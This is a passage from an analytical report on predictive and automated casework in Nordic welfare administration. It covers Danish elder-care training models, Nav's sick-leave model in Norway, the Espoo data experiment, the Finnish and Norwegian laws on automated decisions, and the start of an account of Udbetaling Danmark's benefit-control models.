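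Danish developers avoided this conflict by letting caseworkers ignore the score, and many did. The Swedish approach ensures that the prediction affects decisions, but it also makes errors more serious. If the tool wrongly places someone near the labour market, that person may get little help for months, and a caseworker who rarely departs from the recommendation is unlikely to correct the mistake. The Swedish approach is also legally riskier, because under *Schufa* a recommendation that staff follow as a rule is much closer to an automated decision than STAR's flag was.

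## Predicting the needs of older people, 2019 to 2024

Danish municipalities help older people at home, lend them aids such as walking frames and shower chairs, and offer them physical training. Training can postpone the need for home help, so offering it early to the right people can save staff time and help them manage on their own for longer. Aalborg and later Copenhagen wanted a model to suggest whom to offer it to. Neither city used its model on a real case. Copenhagen's plan led the Danish Data Protection Agency to explain why it wants a clearer legal basis for AI in casework.

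Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *Smart City Analytics*, had already used records of all 27,775 people who received home care in Copenhagen between 2013 and 2017 to predict whose hours of care would rise sharply. Their method reached an AUC of 71.5% and did nearly as well with only limited information about each person. This suggested that a municipality might get a usable ranking without combining files from many departments, which Gladsaxe had planned to do.

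### Aalborg's list of aids

Staff who grant services to older people in Aalborg wondered whether they could predict what someone will need next from the order in which that person borrows aids. For example, a person who borrows a shower chair, then a walking frame and later an adjustable bed is probably getting weaker. The municipality tested the idea with Aarhus University and others in 2018 and 2019. From 2020 to 2022 it developed the idea further as AI-Rehabilitering (AIR), one of the 40 signature projects, which were state-funded AI trials in the public sector. The partners included the municipality of Viborg and DigiRehab, a company with a digital training programme.

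According to Aalborg Kommune's *AIR Slutevaluering* (2022), the municipality's final evaluation, the Aarhus researchers started from the screening that a care assistant makes at the first meeting with an older person. They added the person's aids and then looked ahead in the records. They built three models, which predicted:

- whether the person would complete a course of training
- whether the person would benefit, meaning that their functioning improved significantly, assuming they completed the course
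- how soon the municipality would grant the person an emergency alarm, as a proxy for the risk of falling.

All three models used the same inputs: age, sex, the number of aids, the average loan period and a list of the aids in the order the person borrowed them. The first two models used XGBoost, which the later version of Notifications in Focus also used. The third was a survival model, a type common in cancer research, which estimated how likely the person was to have an alarm by each future day.

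An alarm is an imperfect proxy for falls, because a person gets one only if the municipality grants it. The second model may predict who will get better rather than who will benefit from the training. Someone recovering from a broken hip may improve with or without training, and the evaluation describes no comparison group of similar people who did not train. The model also learned only from people whom staff had already screened, so its estimates are least certain for the overlooked people whom a municipality would most like to find.

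### How accurate the models were

Aalborg reported accuracy, precision and sensitivity (which STAR called coverage). These can be used to calculate two figures that the evaluation does not give. If *p* is the share of people with the outcome, *a* the accuracy, *q* the precision and *s* the sensitivity, the missed cases are (1 − *s*)*p* and the false positives are *sp*(1 − *q*)/*q*. These add up to the total error, 1 − *a*, so *p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *s* + *s*(1 − *q*)/*q*).

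| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Had the outcome (calculated) | Flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will complete the training | 69% | 70% | 96% | about 69% | about 94% |
| Will benefit from it | 68% | 72% | 78% | about 61% | about 66% |

The first model was almost useless. About 69% of the people in the data completed their training, so predicting that everybody would complete it would have been just as accurate. The model predicted that about 94% of them would. It correctly identified roughly a tenth of those who dropped out, and no more than a fifth even allowing for rounding.

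The second model did better. Of the people it flagged, 72% benefited, compared with about 61% of everyone in the data, which is a modest gain. For the third model, Aalborg reported a concordance index of 71%, meaning that the model correctly predicted which of two people would get an alarm first about 71% of the time.

Five caseworkers then tried the models on ten cases each, using real profiles with invented names and identity numbers. They judged 32 of the 50 people ready for training, whereas the municipality had granted training to 22 of them in the second half of 2021. Aalborg Kommune took this as a sign that the tool would make caseworkers consider training more often. The evidence is thin, because nobody asked the caseworkers to judge the same people without the tool, and being ready for training is a looser criterion than being granted it. The caseworkers' judgments also varied widely,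 with two finding nine of their ten people ready and another finding three.

The caseworkers liked the tool, mainly because it gave them a quick overview. One said it showed whether a case was worth pursuing. Such a tool can also lead a caseworker to stop looking into a case. The evaluation mentions this dilemma, since the model does not flag people it predicts will drop out, even if training would suit them for other reasons. Aalborg answered that a caseworker could still grant training to anyone.

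KL's *Intelligent rehabilitering og målrettet tilbud til borgere*, an early description of the project, mentions putting the algorithm into operation. By 2022 Aalborg Municipality was writing that this had not been part of the purpose. It noted that the tool still needed connections to two record systems from different suppliers, that the municipality had no staff who could model the data, and that only Aarhus University knew how to train the algorithm. A company would have had to learn the training well enough to take over the algorithm. The researchers made the code public, but only for three months.

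### Copenhagen's plan

Copenhagen's health and care administration began its own project in spring 2022 and wanted to adapt Aalborg's algorithm. The law firm Horten, which the city asked for advice, described the planned inputs in its memo *Det retlige grundlag for behandling af personoplysninger ved træning af en algoritme* (2022).

| Data | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Age, date of birth, sex, and an identity number replaced by a code | The city's care records |
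| Whether the city had offered the person training | Decisions under section 86 of the Social Services Act |
| Which aids the person had borrowed, and for how long | Decisions under section 112 of the same act |
| Training dates, cancellations and whether the person finished | DigiRehab |
| Signs of loneliness (a later wish) | Answers to a screening questionnaire |

The city would first have had to reconstruct the algorithm to run on Copenhagen's data, and then train it on old cases. The caseworker who assesses older people's needs would see the result and decide. According to the memo, the city did not intend the algorithm to take training away from anyone who would normally get it. Copenhagen also planned a second algorithm of its own. Horten did not examine it, because it was more far-reaching than the first, and there was no reason to go further if the first was unlawful.

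In a memo of 9 May, Københavns Kommune (2023) estimated that 875 people a year would take a particular training course and that 25% of them, about 219, would complete it and benefit. The city expected the algorithm to choose better candidates, more than doubling that number and saving a further 10.8 million kroner a year, equal to 22 full-time posts, because people would start needing home help later.

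Aalborg's results hardly support a doubling. Its model for predicting benefit flagged 78% of the people who benefited and, by the calculation above, about 48% of those who did not. With the same error rates in Copenhagen, where 25% benefit, about 35% of the people flagged would have benefited. Of 875 people, that is about 308 instead of 219, an increase of about 40%. Copenhagen could have done better by choosing only the highest scorers from a much larger group, and a model trained on its own data might have been more accurate. But the city never trained the algorithm, so it had no trial results of its own to justify the estimate.

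### Lawful to train, unlawful to use

Horten advised on 30 September 2022 that the city could neither use the algorithm nor train it. The firm started from the agency's opinion on Asta from May that year, which required a clearer legal basis for more intrusive processing. It accepted that authorities are normally free to choose their working methods and do not need a special law for every IT system. But it considered this algorithm intrusive because it would use large amounts of personal data, some of which could reveal a person's health. For example, a list of someone's aids, combined with their training, age and sex, can show roughly what is wrong with them.

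Horten also argued that training the algorithm would be unfair to the people whose data the city used if the city already knew it could not lawfully use the algorithm afterwards. Copenhagen paused the project and asked the Danish Data Protection Agency to assess the firm's conclusions.

The agency answered on 17 November 2023 and disagreed with Horten about training the model. According to the summary of its opinion in *Forslag til Lov om ændring af ældreloven*, a draft bill from Ældreministeriet, the ministry for older people, the city could develop and retrain the model under the existing provisions that oblige it to provide training and rehabilitation. But the agency required a clearer law for using the model on residents.

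The city had relied on sections 86 and 112 of the Social Services Act. Section 86 obliges municipalities to offer training to people whose functioning has declined after an illness, or who need help to keep up their physical or mental skills. Section 112 obliges them to support people who need aids. The agency found that the sections only require municipalities in general terms to carry out tasks that naturally involve some use of personal data. Neither the sections nor the notes to the bill specify how far that use may go, or whether it may include predictions by an AI model.

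Küçüksu and Olsen quote the agency's reasons for calling the processing intrusive. The agency considered that decision support concerning individual citizens is often intrusive, as is the use of large amounts of data or sensitive data. It wrote in the same opinion that AI is fundamentally different from traditional casework and can draw conclusions far beyond a caseworker's. It also noted that older people were a vulnerable group and would not necessarily foresee that a model was assessing their need for training.

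The three assessments of the algorithm therefore gave three different answers.

| Assessment | Training the algorithm | Using it in casework |
|---|---|---|
| Aalborg, 2020–2022 | Lawful under the rules for research | Not possible with data processed for research, according to Horten |
| Horten, 2022 | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The agency, 2023 | Lawful under existing law | Requires a clearer law |

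The agency's answer left municipalities in the position Horten had warned about, where they may spend money and use residents' data on a model that they may not put into use. To address this, the agency sensibly advised authorities to assess a system's whole life cycle at the start and, where necessary, to seek new legislation as part of the development project, although municipalities cannot pass that legislation themselves.

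The disagreement went beyond these three. Küçüksu and Olsen report that municipalities read the same law differently, and Laage-Thomsen and Ratner (2025) found that this happened in the Aalborg project. Older people in two neighbouring towns could therefore have different protection, or different access to a useful tool, under the same act.

### Did the agency judge the system or AI in general?

Küçüksu and Olsen object that the agency never explained which features of Copenhagen's system made it more intrusive, though they do not dispute that a model differs from a caseworker. The opinion does not describe which data the model would use, how it would process them or how the city would protect them. As far as they can see, the agency also did not find that the city would use irrelevant or unnecessary data. It objected only to the method, so the same information became unlawful to use once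 a model rather than a person evaluated it.

They accept that AI changes the nature of the processing. A model may reach a conclusion that nobody can explain, which could justify special rules. An authority would then need to know which systems have the problem. By contrast, when the parliamentary ombudsman has criticised digital casework, it has been for how authorities had set up a particular system, not for the technology itself.

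The agency has defended a more graduated approach than the opinion suggests. In a January 2024 presentation, *Datatilsynet om databeskyttelse og kunstig intelligens*, Holst-Andersen (2024), a head of unit at the agency, said that how intrusive a system is depends on the type of data, the group of citizens and the intended use. The Copenhagen opinion took account of two of these factors, mentioning sensitive data and a vulnerable group. Criticism of its passage about conclusions "far beyond" a human caseworker's ability is still fair, since that hardly describes an algorithm that used a handful of facts about age, sex and borrowed aids and was right 68% of the time.

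Horten's table of inputs makes it possible to attempt the assessment that Küçüksu and Olsen missed. Several points support a mild view of the system. All the data came from elder care, and a caseworker could have read them in the person's file. The result would be an offer of training, which is much milder than an investigation by child protection. Unlike the Gladsaxe model, the tool was to be part of the ordinary assessment of people who already received services.

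There are also objections to the system. The aids reveal something about a person's health, and someone who asks for a shower chair does not expect the city to calculate whether they are worth training. A frail person with a low score could also miss out on an offer, as the Aalborg caseworker's remark suggests. Copenhagen's assurance that nobody would lose training depended on caseworkers who might have only a few minutes for each case. The wish to add data on loneliness shows how such a system can grow once it is running.

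A specific assessment might well have led to the same result, because sensitive data need a legal basis with specific safeguards, and the general duties in the Social Services Act contain none. But other municipalities could have learned from it what they could change, for example by leaving out certain data, informing people beforehand or showing caseworkers only positive suggestions. They could not learn this from the reasoning about AI in general. Küçüksu and Olsen write that municipalities became very cautious, and that some shut systems down for fear of breaking the rules, whatever the systems' purpose.

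Municipal casework also includes automation with larger effects. In March 2024, Copenhagen's Citizens' Adviser, an office that handles complaints about the city, published a review of the city's use of AI in casework. The review lists systems that make decisions on their own and write the letters among the digital aids that casework may involve (Borgerrådgiveren, 2024). Such software often follows fixed rules, which makes it easier to explain than a model, but a refusal may well matter more to the person concerned than a suggestion of training.

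### The signature projects and the "digital graveyard"

Aalborg's project was one of the first signature projects to finish. *Status på signaturprojekterne 2022* (2022), from the Danish Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), lists it among seven completed projects. Half of the 40 projects belonged to municipalities and half to the regions, which run the hospitals. In November 2024 the consultancy Deloitte evaluated all 40 in the agency's *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024).

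| Status in November 2024 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Finished and in use | 6 |
| Finished but not in use, mainly for legal reasons | 4 |
| Finished but not in use, mainly because the model did not perform well enough | 4 |
| Finished but not in use because of resources, data or organisation | 8 |
| Still running, including five that continued after the state money ended | 18 |

Of the 22 finished projects, 6 (27%) went into use. All six saved money or time, and they were mostly in administration or in technical and environmental work. They used less sensitive data and did not support decisions about people's rights or safety. FleetOptimiser, which grew out of a project in Syddjurs and helps organisations manage their vehicles, had spread to 12 organisations.

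The most common problem across all the projects was data. Municipalities often had too few cases, or had changed their systems and registration practices, so old and new records did not match. The second most common problem was uncertainty about the law. In Køge the model gave good results, but the municipality could find no legal basis for using it.

The legal category probably understates the effect of the law. The evaluation's example of weak performance is a project in Aarhus, where the model had less information than the caseworkers it was supposed to help because the municipality had decided for legal reasons not to merge data. Data shortages can also have legal causes. Municipalities can enlarge their training data by training a model across several authorities without moving the records, which students in the Aalborg project tried with good results. But according to the evaluation,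 this also needs a legal basis.

Küçüksu and Olsen use the phrase "digital graveyard", which Bagger and colleagues had used in 2023, for AI systems that the Danish state supported with millions of kroner and that authorities shelved before using. They attribute the shelving to the unclear law and the agency's opinions. This explanation fits Copenhagen's and Køge's models well. It fits the signature projects as a whole less well, because the law was the main barrier reported for only 4 of the 16 unused projects, or 5 if the Aarhus project is reclassified from performance to law. The scheme was also partly meant to find out where AI works, so a trial that showed a model to be too inaccurate was useful, although "graveyard" suggests that every unused model was a loss.

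The regulator was only one cause of the legal uncertainty. When the agency surveyed public authorities' use of AI in 2023, some had chosen a legal basis that the agency considered unsuitable, and a few could not name one. The participants in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's evaluation asked for clearer central guidance and for sector laws that state when AI is allowed. Deloitte also suggested binding answers like those that Danish taxpayers can buy from the tax authority, which would have let a municipality find out before the work began whether it would be allowed to use the finished model.

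The state instead set up a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators advise a project on the law while it is being developed. The first round had 23 applicants, including Copenhagen, Aalborg and Aarhus, which applied with the software company Systematic. Københavns Kommune's *Slutrapport for regulatorisk sandkasseforløb* (2026) reports that the regulators chose two projects, including theirs. By then the cities wanted help with speech recognition for care staff rather than with predicting older people's needs.

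### Why the press paid little attention

The models for older people ended much as the Gladsaxe model did, finished or half-finished but unused. They caused no comparable scandal, although the media knew about them. In February 2020, the Danish television programme *21 Søndag* broadcast a fairly long item on rehabilitation with AI, which Aarhus Universitet listed among the project's news.

The most obvious explanation is the purpose, since few people fear an offer of balance training, while any contact from child protection carries the threat of losing a child. The data were also less provocative, because Copenhagen did not plan to combine care records with employment, housing or dental files. Older people who already receive home help are also used to the municipality knowing a good deal about them.

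The way the dispute developed probably mattered as much. In 2018 the government included Gladsaxe's idea in a plan about "ghettos", where journalists discovered it. No minister attached Copenhagen's model to a controversial policy, and the city consulted the regulator before using anyone's data. The argument took place in legal memos and letters about sections of the Social Services Act, and newspapers had no affected person to interview. The conclusion that the city needed a clearer law also left critics and supporters little to argue about.

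This also meant the public never discussed whether the model was a good idea. Aalborg's evaluation includes the opinions of 13 caseworkers but no older people, and Copenhagen's memos describe what residents would gain but don't record anyone asking them. Some might have welcomed an earlier offer, while others might have minded a model judging whether training them would be worthwhile.

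## Norway and Finland: advice from the regulator and changes in the law, 2017 to 2026

Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, asked the Norwegian Data Protection Authority for advice when its model for people on sick leave was almost ready for use, whereas Copenhagen had asked the Danish regulator before using anyone's data. Nav and the authority went through the legal questions in the authority's regulatory sandbox from spring to autumn 2021. Finland had no comparable test of a predictive model, but it changed its administrative law before Norway did.

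### Nav's sick-leave model

Norwegian law sets deadlines for following up a person on sick leave. The employee and the employer must meet within seven weeks. After eight weeks Nav checks whether the person is doing some work or has a reason not to. By week 26 Nav must hold a larger meeting, "dialogue meeting 2", with the employee, the employer and usually the doctor, unless the meeting is "obviously unnecessary". Nav must decide in week 17 whether to call it, so an adviser has to predict whether the person will be well again nine weeks later. Nav suspected that it was calling many unnecessary meetings.

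The model was meant to help with that guess by predicting how long the absence would last. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's final report from the sandbox, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), describes the model. Nav trained it on records of people with earlier sick leave. The inputs included the diagnosis, the person's sick-leave history and the doctor's free-text comments on the sick note. In an early design, the adviser saw the prediction, three factors that pointed to a longer absence, three that pointed to a shorter one, and whether the employee and the employer thought they needed a meeting.

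The length of an absence is a proxy for whether a meeting would help. Some pregnant women have long absences but obviously do not need a meeting. The same may be true of people on a partial disability pension who spend a year on sick leave from their remaining work while they wait for a full pension. Even a perfect forecast of length would give the wrong advice in these cases, so the sandbox report suggests that Nav might have to identify them separately.

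### How Nav examined fairness

Nav focused on outcome fairness, meaning whether the model's results are fairly distributed across groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and diagnosis. An unfair model might, for example, miss a larger share of the women who need a meeting than of the men. Nav considered it less serious to call an unnecessary meeting than to miss a necessary one, because the law makes holding a meeting the norm. The report describes this method but gives no results for any group.

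The authority invited the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud to discuss which groups Nav should compare. Besides those Nav had chosen, the report mentions people with addictions, people who care for relatives and people with low incomes. Testing for bias against these groups is legally harder. Nav can check for bias by diagnosis with data the model already uses, but to check for bias by income it would have to add information unrelated to the meeting. That needs a new legal assessment, and people on sick leave would hardly expect Nav to use such information. The report mentions anonymised or synthetic data as a possible solution, but the participants did not explore this in depth.

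A model's unfairness can also be measured, because its errors can be counted, whereas nobody knows how evenly advisers treat different groups across thousands of judgments. This is a good argument for testing models, but a measured error rate can make a model look worse than advisers whose errors nobody has counted. Nav would have to test its advisers' decisions in the same way to know which was fairer. The authority doubted that discrimination law allows anyone to set an acceptable error rate.

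### Lawful to use, doubtful to train

Nav relied on Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR and, because the model used health data, on Article 9(2)(b), which covers duties and rights under social security law. Both require a basis in national law. Section 8-7a of the National Insurance Act requires Nav to judge whether a meeting is obviously unnecessary, and section 21-4 lets it collect the information it needs for its tasks. Nav argued that the law did not have to mention the method, as long as the method was necessary and proportionate. The authority agreed that such a legal basis could be enough for using the model as decision support.

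The authority reached a different conclusion about training the model. The provisions let Nav process data to decide a particular person's case. Training requires far more data, much of it about health, from people who are no longer on sick leave and have nothing to gain from the result. The authority doubted that the provisions covered this. Because it also made a legal basis for training a condition for using the model, its favourable answer on use had no practical effect. The conclusion was non-binding guidance.

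Less than two years later the Danish Data Protection Agency told Copenhagen the opposite, that it could train its model under existing law but needed a clearer law to use it. Both regulators wanted a clearer legal basis for more intrusive processing, but they disagreed about which stage was more intrusive.

The statutes explain part of the difference. Norwegian law requires Nav to answer a precise question about each person in week 17, while the Danish provisions only oblige municipalities in general terms to offer training and aids. The rest arises because the regulators were concerned about different people. The Norwegian authority focused on those whose old records would serve a new purpose, and the Danish agency on those a model would assess. The Danish approach has the advantage of being strictest where a mistake can affect someone's treatment, while the Norwegian approach gives more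 weight to purpose limitation. Neither project could go into use without new legislation.

### A meeting as an automated decision

In the long run Nav wanted to automate the decision about the meeting completely, so the authority considered whether the decision affects a person significantly enough to fall under the prohibition in Article 22. An automatic summons might well do so, because the person must attend and can in the most extreme case lose sick pay for staying away. A decision not to call someone might fall outside the prohibition, because it creates no new duty and the person can still ask for a meeting, though the report adds that not everyone on sick leave has the strength to ask.

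The authority saw no Article 22 problem as long as advisers really made the decision. But it warned of "stealth automation", in which busy advisers accept whatever the model suggests, and recommended training and routines for detecting it. The *Schufa* judgment of 2023 makes this risk more serious, and Nav would now need to know how often its advisers depart from the model.

### What Nav did next

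Nav responded by asking for legislation. In slides from autumn 2021, it had already asked whether the rules on machine learning belonged in general administrative law or in separate statutes, and whether they should cover one service or all of them. In a later presentation, Nav cited its experience from the sandbox as evidence that AI requires regulation in new areas. Nav does not appear to have put the model into ordinary use. This is an inference from the authority's condition and Nav's call for new law, since Nav did not announce a closure in either set of slides.

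The problem the model was meant to address remained. *Navs innsats for å forhindre frafall fra arbeidslivet*, an audit by Norway's auditor general (Riksrevisjonen), found that the responsible ministry did not ensure that Nav followed up people on sick leave well enough. Predicting the length of absences might have helped with one part of the follow-up, choosing whom to meet, but Nav never got to test this.

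### The Espoo experiment

Finland's best-known attempt to predict people's need for services began in the same year as the Gladsaxe model. In June 2017 Tieto (2017), a Nordic IT company, announced that it and the city of Espoo, near Helsinki, would combine the social and health records of every resident with customer data from early childhood education. The records ran from 2002 to 2016. The partners wanted to find ways to offer services earlier, for example to prevent social exclusion.

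Tieto's *The City of Espoo* reports that the data covered about 520,000 people and more than 37 million contacts with services, or roughly 70 per person. Espoo had fewer than 300,000 residents at the time, so the data must also have covered many people who had moved away or died. Tieto concealed names, identity numbers and addresses when it collected the data. According to VentureBeat's *Finnish city Espoo pioneers civic AI with education and explainability*, the system could still link all of a resident's records, but nobody looking at the data could tell who the resident was. The article calls this anonymisation, but under the GDPR, which did not yet apply when the experiment began, data that can be linked person by person would often still count as personal data.

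In June 2018, Tieto reported about 280 factors that predicted a child becoming a client of the child welfare services (Tieto 2018). No factor was a risk alone, but several together could be. Gladsaxe had hoped to find the same kind of combinations using the records of only about 5,000 children.

The number 280 is weak evidence of how well anyone could predict which families would need help, because in data on half a million people even a factor that raises the chance very slightly will show up as a statistical connection. Judging the result would require knowing how many children with a given combination of factors became clients and how many did not. The outcome was also a proxy, as in the Danish models.

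The city had planned an experiment from the start. Electronic Specifier's *Testing AI to identify service pathways* quotes Päivi Sutinen, Espoo's services development director, who called it a "one-off batch run" and one of a series of trials. A system for daily use would have needed continuously updated records. It would also have had to identify people so that social workers could contact them, which would have removed the privacy protection that made the experiment acceptable. In September 2018 the research centre FCAI, which worked with the city, wrote that the results were "only experimental for now".

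According to Aalto University's *Artificial intelligence helps to detect rare diseases and risk factors*, the findings helped Espoo's social workers to plan and target preventive services. Tieto concluded that the experiment had demonstrated a significant role for AI in health care, although the partners had only analysed old records and had not tested a service on anyone. Such claims can have effects beyond the experiment. The DIGITO project's *Implementing AI in public services*, which studied the partners' communication and the press coverage, builds on earlier research showing that the media create expectations of new technology.

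Espoo merged a whole population's records, which Gladsaxe had only planned to do, but it caused no comparable scandal. This suggests that Danish critics objected to more than the merging. Espoo did not intend to contact the families it found, and no minister had put the idea into a plan about immigrants. A later Finnish project, MAITE, also looked for groups rather than named people. FCAI's *Can we anticipate use of social and health care services* (2023) describes how the project used machine learning to identify groups of older people likely to need many different services.

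### Two laws on automated decisions

Finland and Norway have since written general rules on automation into their administrative law. The table shows how the main rules compare.

| | Finland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 May 2023 | Adopted in June 2025, takes effect in 2027 |
| Decisions without a human | Allowed if the case needs no individual assessment | Allowed under ordinary case-handling rules, but Article 22 decisions need a special legal basis |
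| Machine learning in such decisions | Excluded | Not excluded by the act itself |
| What the person must be told | That a computer made the decision, and how to contest it | How an Article 22 decision came about, and that a human can check it |
| What the authority must publish | Its decision to start using the system | The system's legal content, unless special reasons speak against it |
| Models that only advise | Not covered | Covered by the general permission, but not by the right to an explanation |

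The Finnish government proposed its rules on automated decisions in September 2022. Authorities such as the tax administration and the social insurance institution, Kela, were already making such decisions, and the new law was to give them a common basis. Parliament approved the proposal on 23 February 2023, according to *Automated decision-making* by Varma, a pension insurer that applies the rules. Systems already in use had 18 months to comply, until 31 October 2024.

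Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, describes the Finnish rules as covering only fully automated decisions in which the computer applies conditions that people wrote in advance. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, does not use learning AI for automated decisions, and it refers cases to an official when they need further investigation or individual assessment. Under the rules, a computer could grant a benefit to a person whose income is below a fixed limit, but it could not refuse one on the grounds that people with similar records were often ineligible.

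People must also be able to have the whole decision reviewed. Varma states in each automated decision that a computer made it, and gives the address of a web page that explains the process. Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has handled some requests for review automatically, but only when it grants the request, and a customs official makes all adverse decisions. This division is sensible because the people who lose are the most likely to need someone to look at their case.

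The act does not cover decision support. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, explains that a case is not automated decision-making under the act if its system prepares a draft and an officer decides. An authority must publish its decision to automate a simple approval, but these rules do not require it to publish a decision to use a machine-learning model whose suggestion an official accepts in a few seconds. The GDPR still applies to the model, and after the *Schufa* judgment the official's decision may fall under Article 22.

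Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko at the University of Helsinki read all the statements that organisations and others submitted while the Finnish rules were being drafted. The university's *Empowering Citizens* summarises their criticism that the reform overlooks ordinary citizens and turns them into quality controllers of the administration. The right to a review does more for people who notice an error and complain than for those who assume that the computer is right.

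### Norway's technology-neutral act

In June 2025 the Storting, Norway's parliament, passed a new Public Administration Act to replace the one from 1967. It takes effect in 2027, according to *Ny forvaltningslov*, a presentation for municipalities (Pedersen, 2026). The text of the Act is in Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 119 (2024–2025)* (2025).

Section 11 allows authorities to automate case handling, including decisions, if they meet the requirements that otherwise apply. Decisions covered by Article 22 also need a special legal basis, which the government can provide by regulation for a particular field. Section 12 gives the person a right to an explanation and to a manual check. It also requires the authority to prevent unjustified discrimination and to use suitable mathematical and statistical methods, particularly for profiling. The Norwegian legislature thus expected that some automated decisions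 might rest on profiling, whereas Finland ruled out such decisions.

The special legal basis can also come from a separate statute. Stortinget's *Innst. 371 L (2025–2026)*, a committee recommendation, deals with a bill that would give Husbanken, the state housing bank, such a basis. Husbanken makes more than 1.5 million decisions on housing benefit a year.

It is less clear how much the act helps with models that only advise. Küçüksu and Olsen consider section 11 sufficient for using AI in casework when combined with the general principle that intrusive decisions need a clear legal basis. But they also quote the ministry's explanation that the section restates existing law and does not permit more automation. If the ministry is right, the section does not solve Nav's problem, because existing law did not give Nav permission to train a model on old cases.

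A regulation might solve it, since section 11 lets the government issue rules on developing automated systems as well as using them. It is unclear whether such a rule could also authorise an agency to reuse thousands of people's diagnoses. In September 2025 the justice ministry asked for advice on what a regulation should contain. Sivilombudet, the parliamentary ombudsman, welcomed being consulted so early, and Advokatforeningen, the bar association, supported having rules on automation in the act.

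Section 13, on documenting the legal content of automated systems, may prove the most demanding for Nav. *Kan være uklart hvilke juridiske tolkninger Navs koding av regelverket bygger på* (Kristiansen 2026) reports on a study that researchers at Oslo Metropolitan University carried out from 2022 to 2025, funded by Nav's directorate. Turning a statute into code means deciding exactly what each word means. At Nav, teams of lawyers and developers make these decisions, including very basic ones, without a common method for choosing which to refer to a higher level. Documentation is sometimes incomplete, and it can be unclear which legal interpretation the code rests on.

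Knut Fossestøl, who led the study with Julia Köhler-Olsen, called this "potentially very serious", because an interpretation written into code affects every similar case. The researchers give the example of "health", which is part of the assessment of whether a person qualifies for work assessment allowance. The finding also limits the case for Finland's preference for rule-based systems, which are easier to explain than a statistical model only if the authority has written down what the rules mean.

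### What early advice achieved

Küçüksu and Olsen recommend that Denmark, where the dispute has been about decision support rather than full automation, learn from Norway and Finland when it writes a general AI law. A Danish bill was in consultation from 14 September to 12 October 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026). The Finnish duty to publish and the Norwegian right to an explanation would be useful additions. But neither country has settled the question that stopped Copenhagen's model, because Finland's rules do not cover advisory tools and Norway's permission for them restates the old law.

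Talking to the regulator did not bring Nav a working model either. Nav did avoid a scandal, and within months it had an answer that showed exactly what was missing from the law. Copenhagen, which had no sandbox, also avoided a scandal and ended without a model. The advice might have been more useful earlier, because Nav entered the sandbox with a nearly finished tool and learned there that it might not have been allowed to develop it.

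It is also hard to credit the sandbox with preventing scandals, because nobody can know whether the Norwegian press would have objected to a model that decides who gets invited to a meeting. There was also less AI that could have caused a scandal. Fewer than half of the roughly 200 state bodies that Riksrevisjonen examined for an audit published in 2024 had any experience of developing or using AI.

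In both countries, the systems that clearly work mostly make automated decisions using fixed rules, and they depend more on legislation than on advice. The Norwegian sandbox has continued and published a report on child welfare in 2026. When an authority lacks a legal basis, however, the sandbox can only point this out, and the Storting or the government has to provide one.

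## Benefit control in Denmark, 2012 to 2026

The national benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, was already running models on the records of millions of people to choose whose payments to investigate while Danish municipalities argued over whether the law let them use a model to offer someone balance training. Parliament had given the agency the powers to do so in 2012 and 2015, before the dispute over Gladsaxe. A press investigation in 2023 and a report by Amnesty International in 2024 made the models widely known, but ministers did not suspend them.

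### How the agency came to link the registers

Parliament founded Udbetaling Danmark in 2010 to take over benefit payments from the municipalities. The agency opened in 2012 and now pays out about 260 billion kroner a year, including state pensions, child benefits and parental leave benefits. It has no employees of its own, and ATP, a statutory pension institution, supplies its staff and IT.

Eiriksson (2019), then deputy director of the legal think tank Justitia, traced the growth of the benefits agency's powers in *Udbetaling Danmarks systematiske overvågning* ("Udbetaling Danmark's systematic surveillance"). A 2012 act let the agency, Udbetaling Danmark, demand information about the finances and holidays of claimants and their households without consent, and match it against other authorities' records. The Joint Data Unit, which parliament set up inside the agency in 2015, also matches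 registers for the municipalities. By 2019 the agency's powers also covered people whom the authorities only presumed to live with a claimant. AlgorithmWatch noted in *In a quest to optimize welfare management, Denmark built a surveillance behemoth* that the agency can therefore access data on people who receive no benefits.

All the major parties backed the 2015 act. *How Denmark’s Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023), an investigation by the magazine Wired and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes the politics behind it. In 2011 the IT company KMD estimated that up to 5% of welfare payments were fraudulent, a figure some academics criticised. The consultancy Deloitte then told the finance ministry that risk scoring could save €126 million in the short term. The employment minister who took office in June 2015 introduced random airport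 checks to catch claimants on undeclared holidays, and proposed giving the new unit access to electricity and water bills.

Nobody knows how much money Denmark loses to wrongful benefit payments. Eiriksson cites a 2011 study that estimated them at 5 to 10 billion kroner a year. That estimate has considerable uncertainty and includes the authorities' own mistakes. In 2018 all municipal and agency controls together produced about 552 million kroner in repayments and expected savings, so either the estimate was far too high or the controls missed about nine-tenths of the wrongful payments.

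The Joint Data Unit uses nine registers from five public authorities, in addition to the agency's own systems. The population register holds each person's address, moves, citizenship and family relationships, and the building register holds the size of the home and the number of rooms. Other registers cover income, tax, companies, vehicles and other benefits. A separate unit asks foreign authorities about residence, property, travel and benefits abroad.

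Danish officials divide benefit control into three steps: checking an application, monitoring changes in the recipient's circumstances, and investigating cases that look suspicious. The models are used mainly in the third step, so they score people whom the authorities have already found eligible.

### The four known models

In 2019 the agency reportedly used about 60 algorithms. In 2023 it told the Danish Data Protection Agency about only six control tools that used AI, according to the parliamentary ombudsman's opinion *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025). Most of the 60 were probably fixed search criteria, such as a rule that picks out pensioners with a certain kind of address.

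Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes four models in detail. It relies on documents in which the agency had blacked out many inputs and the weight of each one.

| Model | What the agency wants to find | Known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious employment | Jobs that exist only on paper, to qualify for parental leave benefits | Length of contract, pay, a pay rise before the leave, failure to return to the job, family ownership of the company |
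| Unusual sickness absence | Suspicious patterns of sick leave | Blacked out |
| Really single | Undeclared partners of people who receive extra child allowance or pension as singles | Income, marital status, earlier partners, length of stay in the area, size of home |
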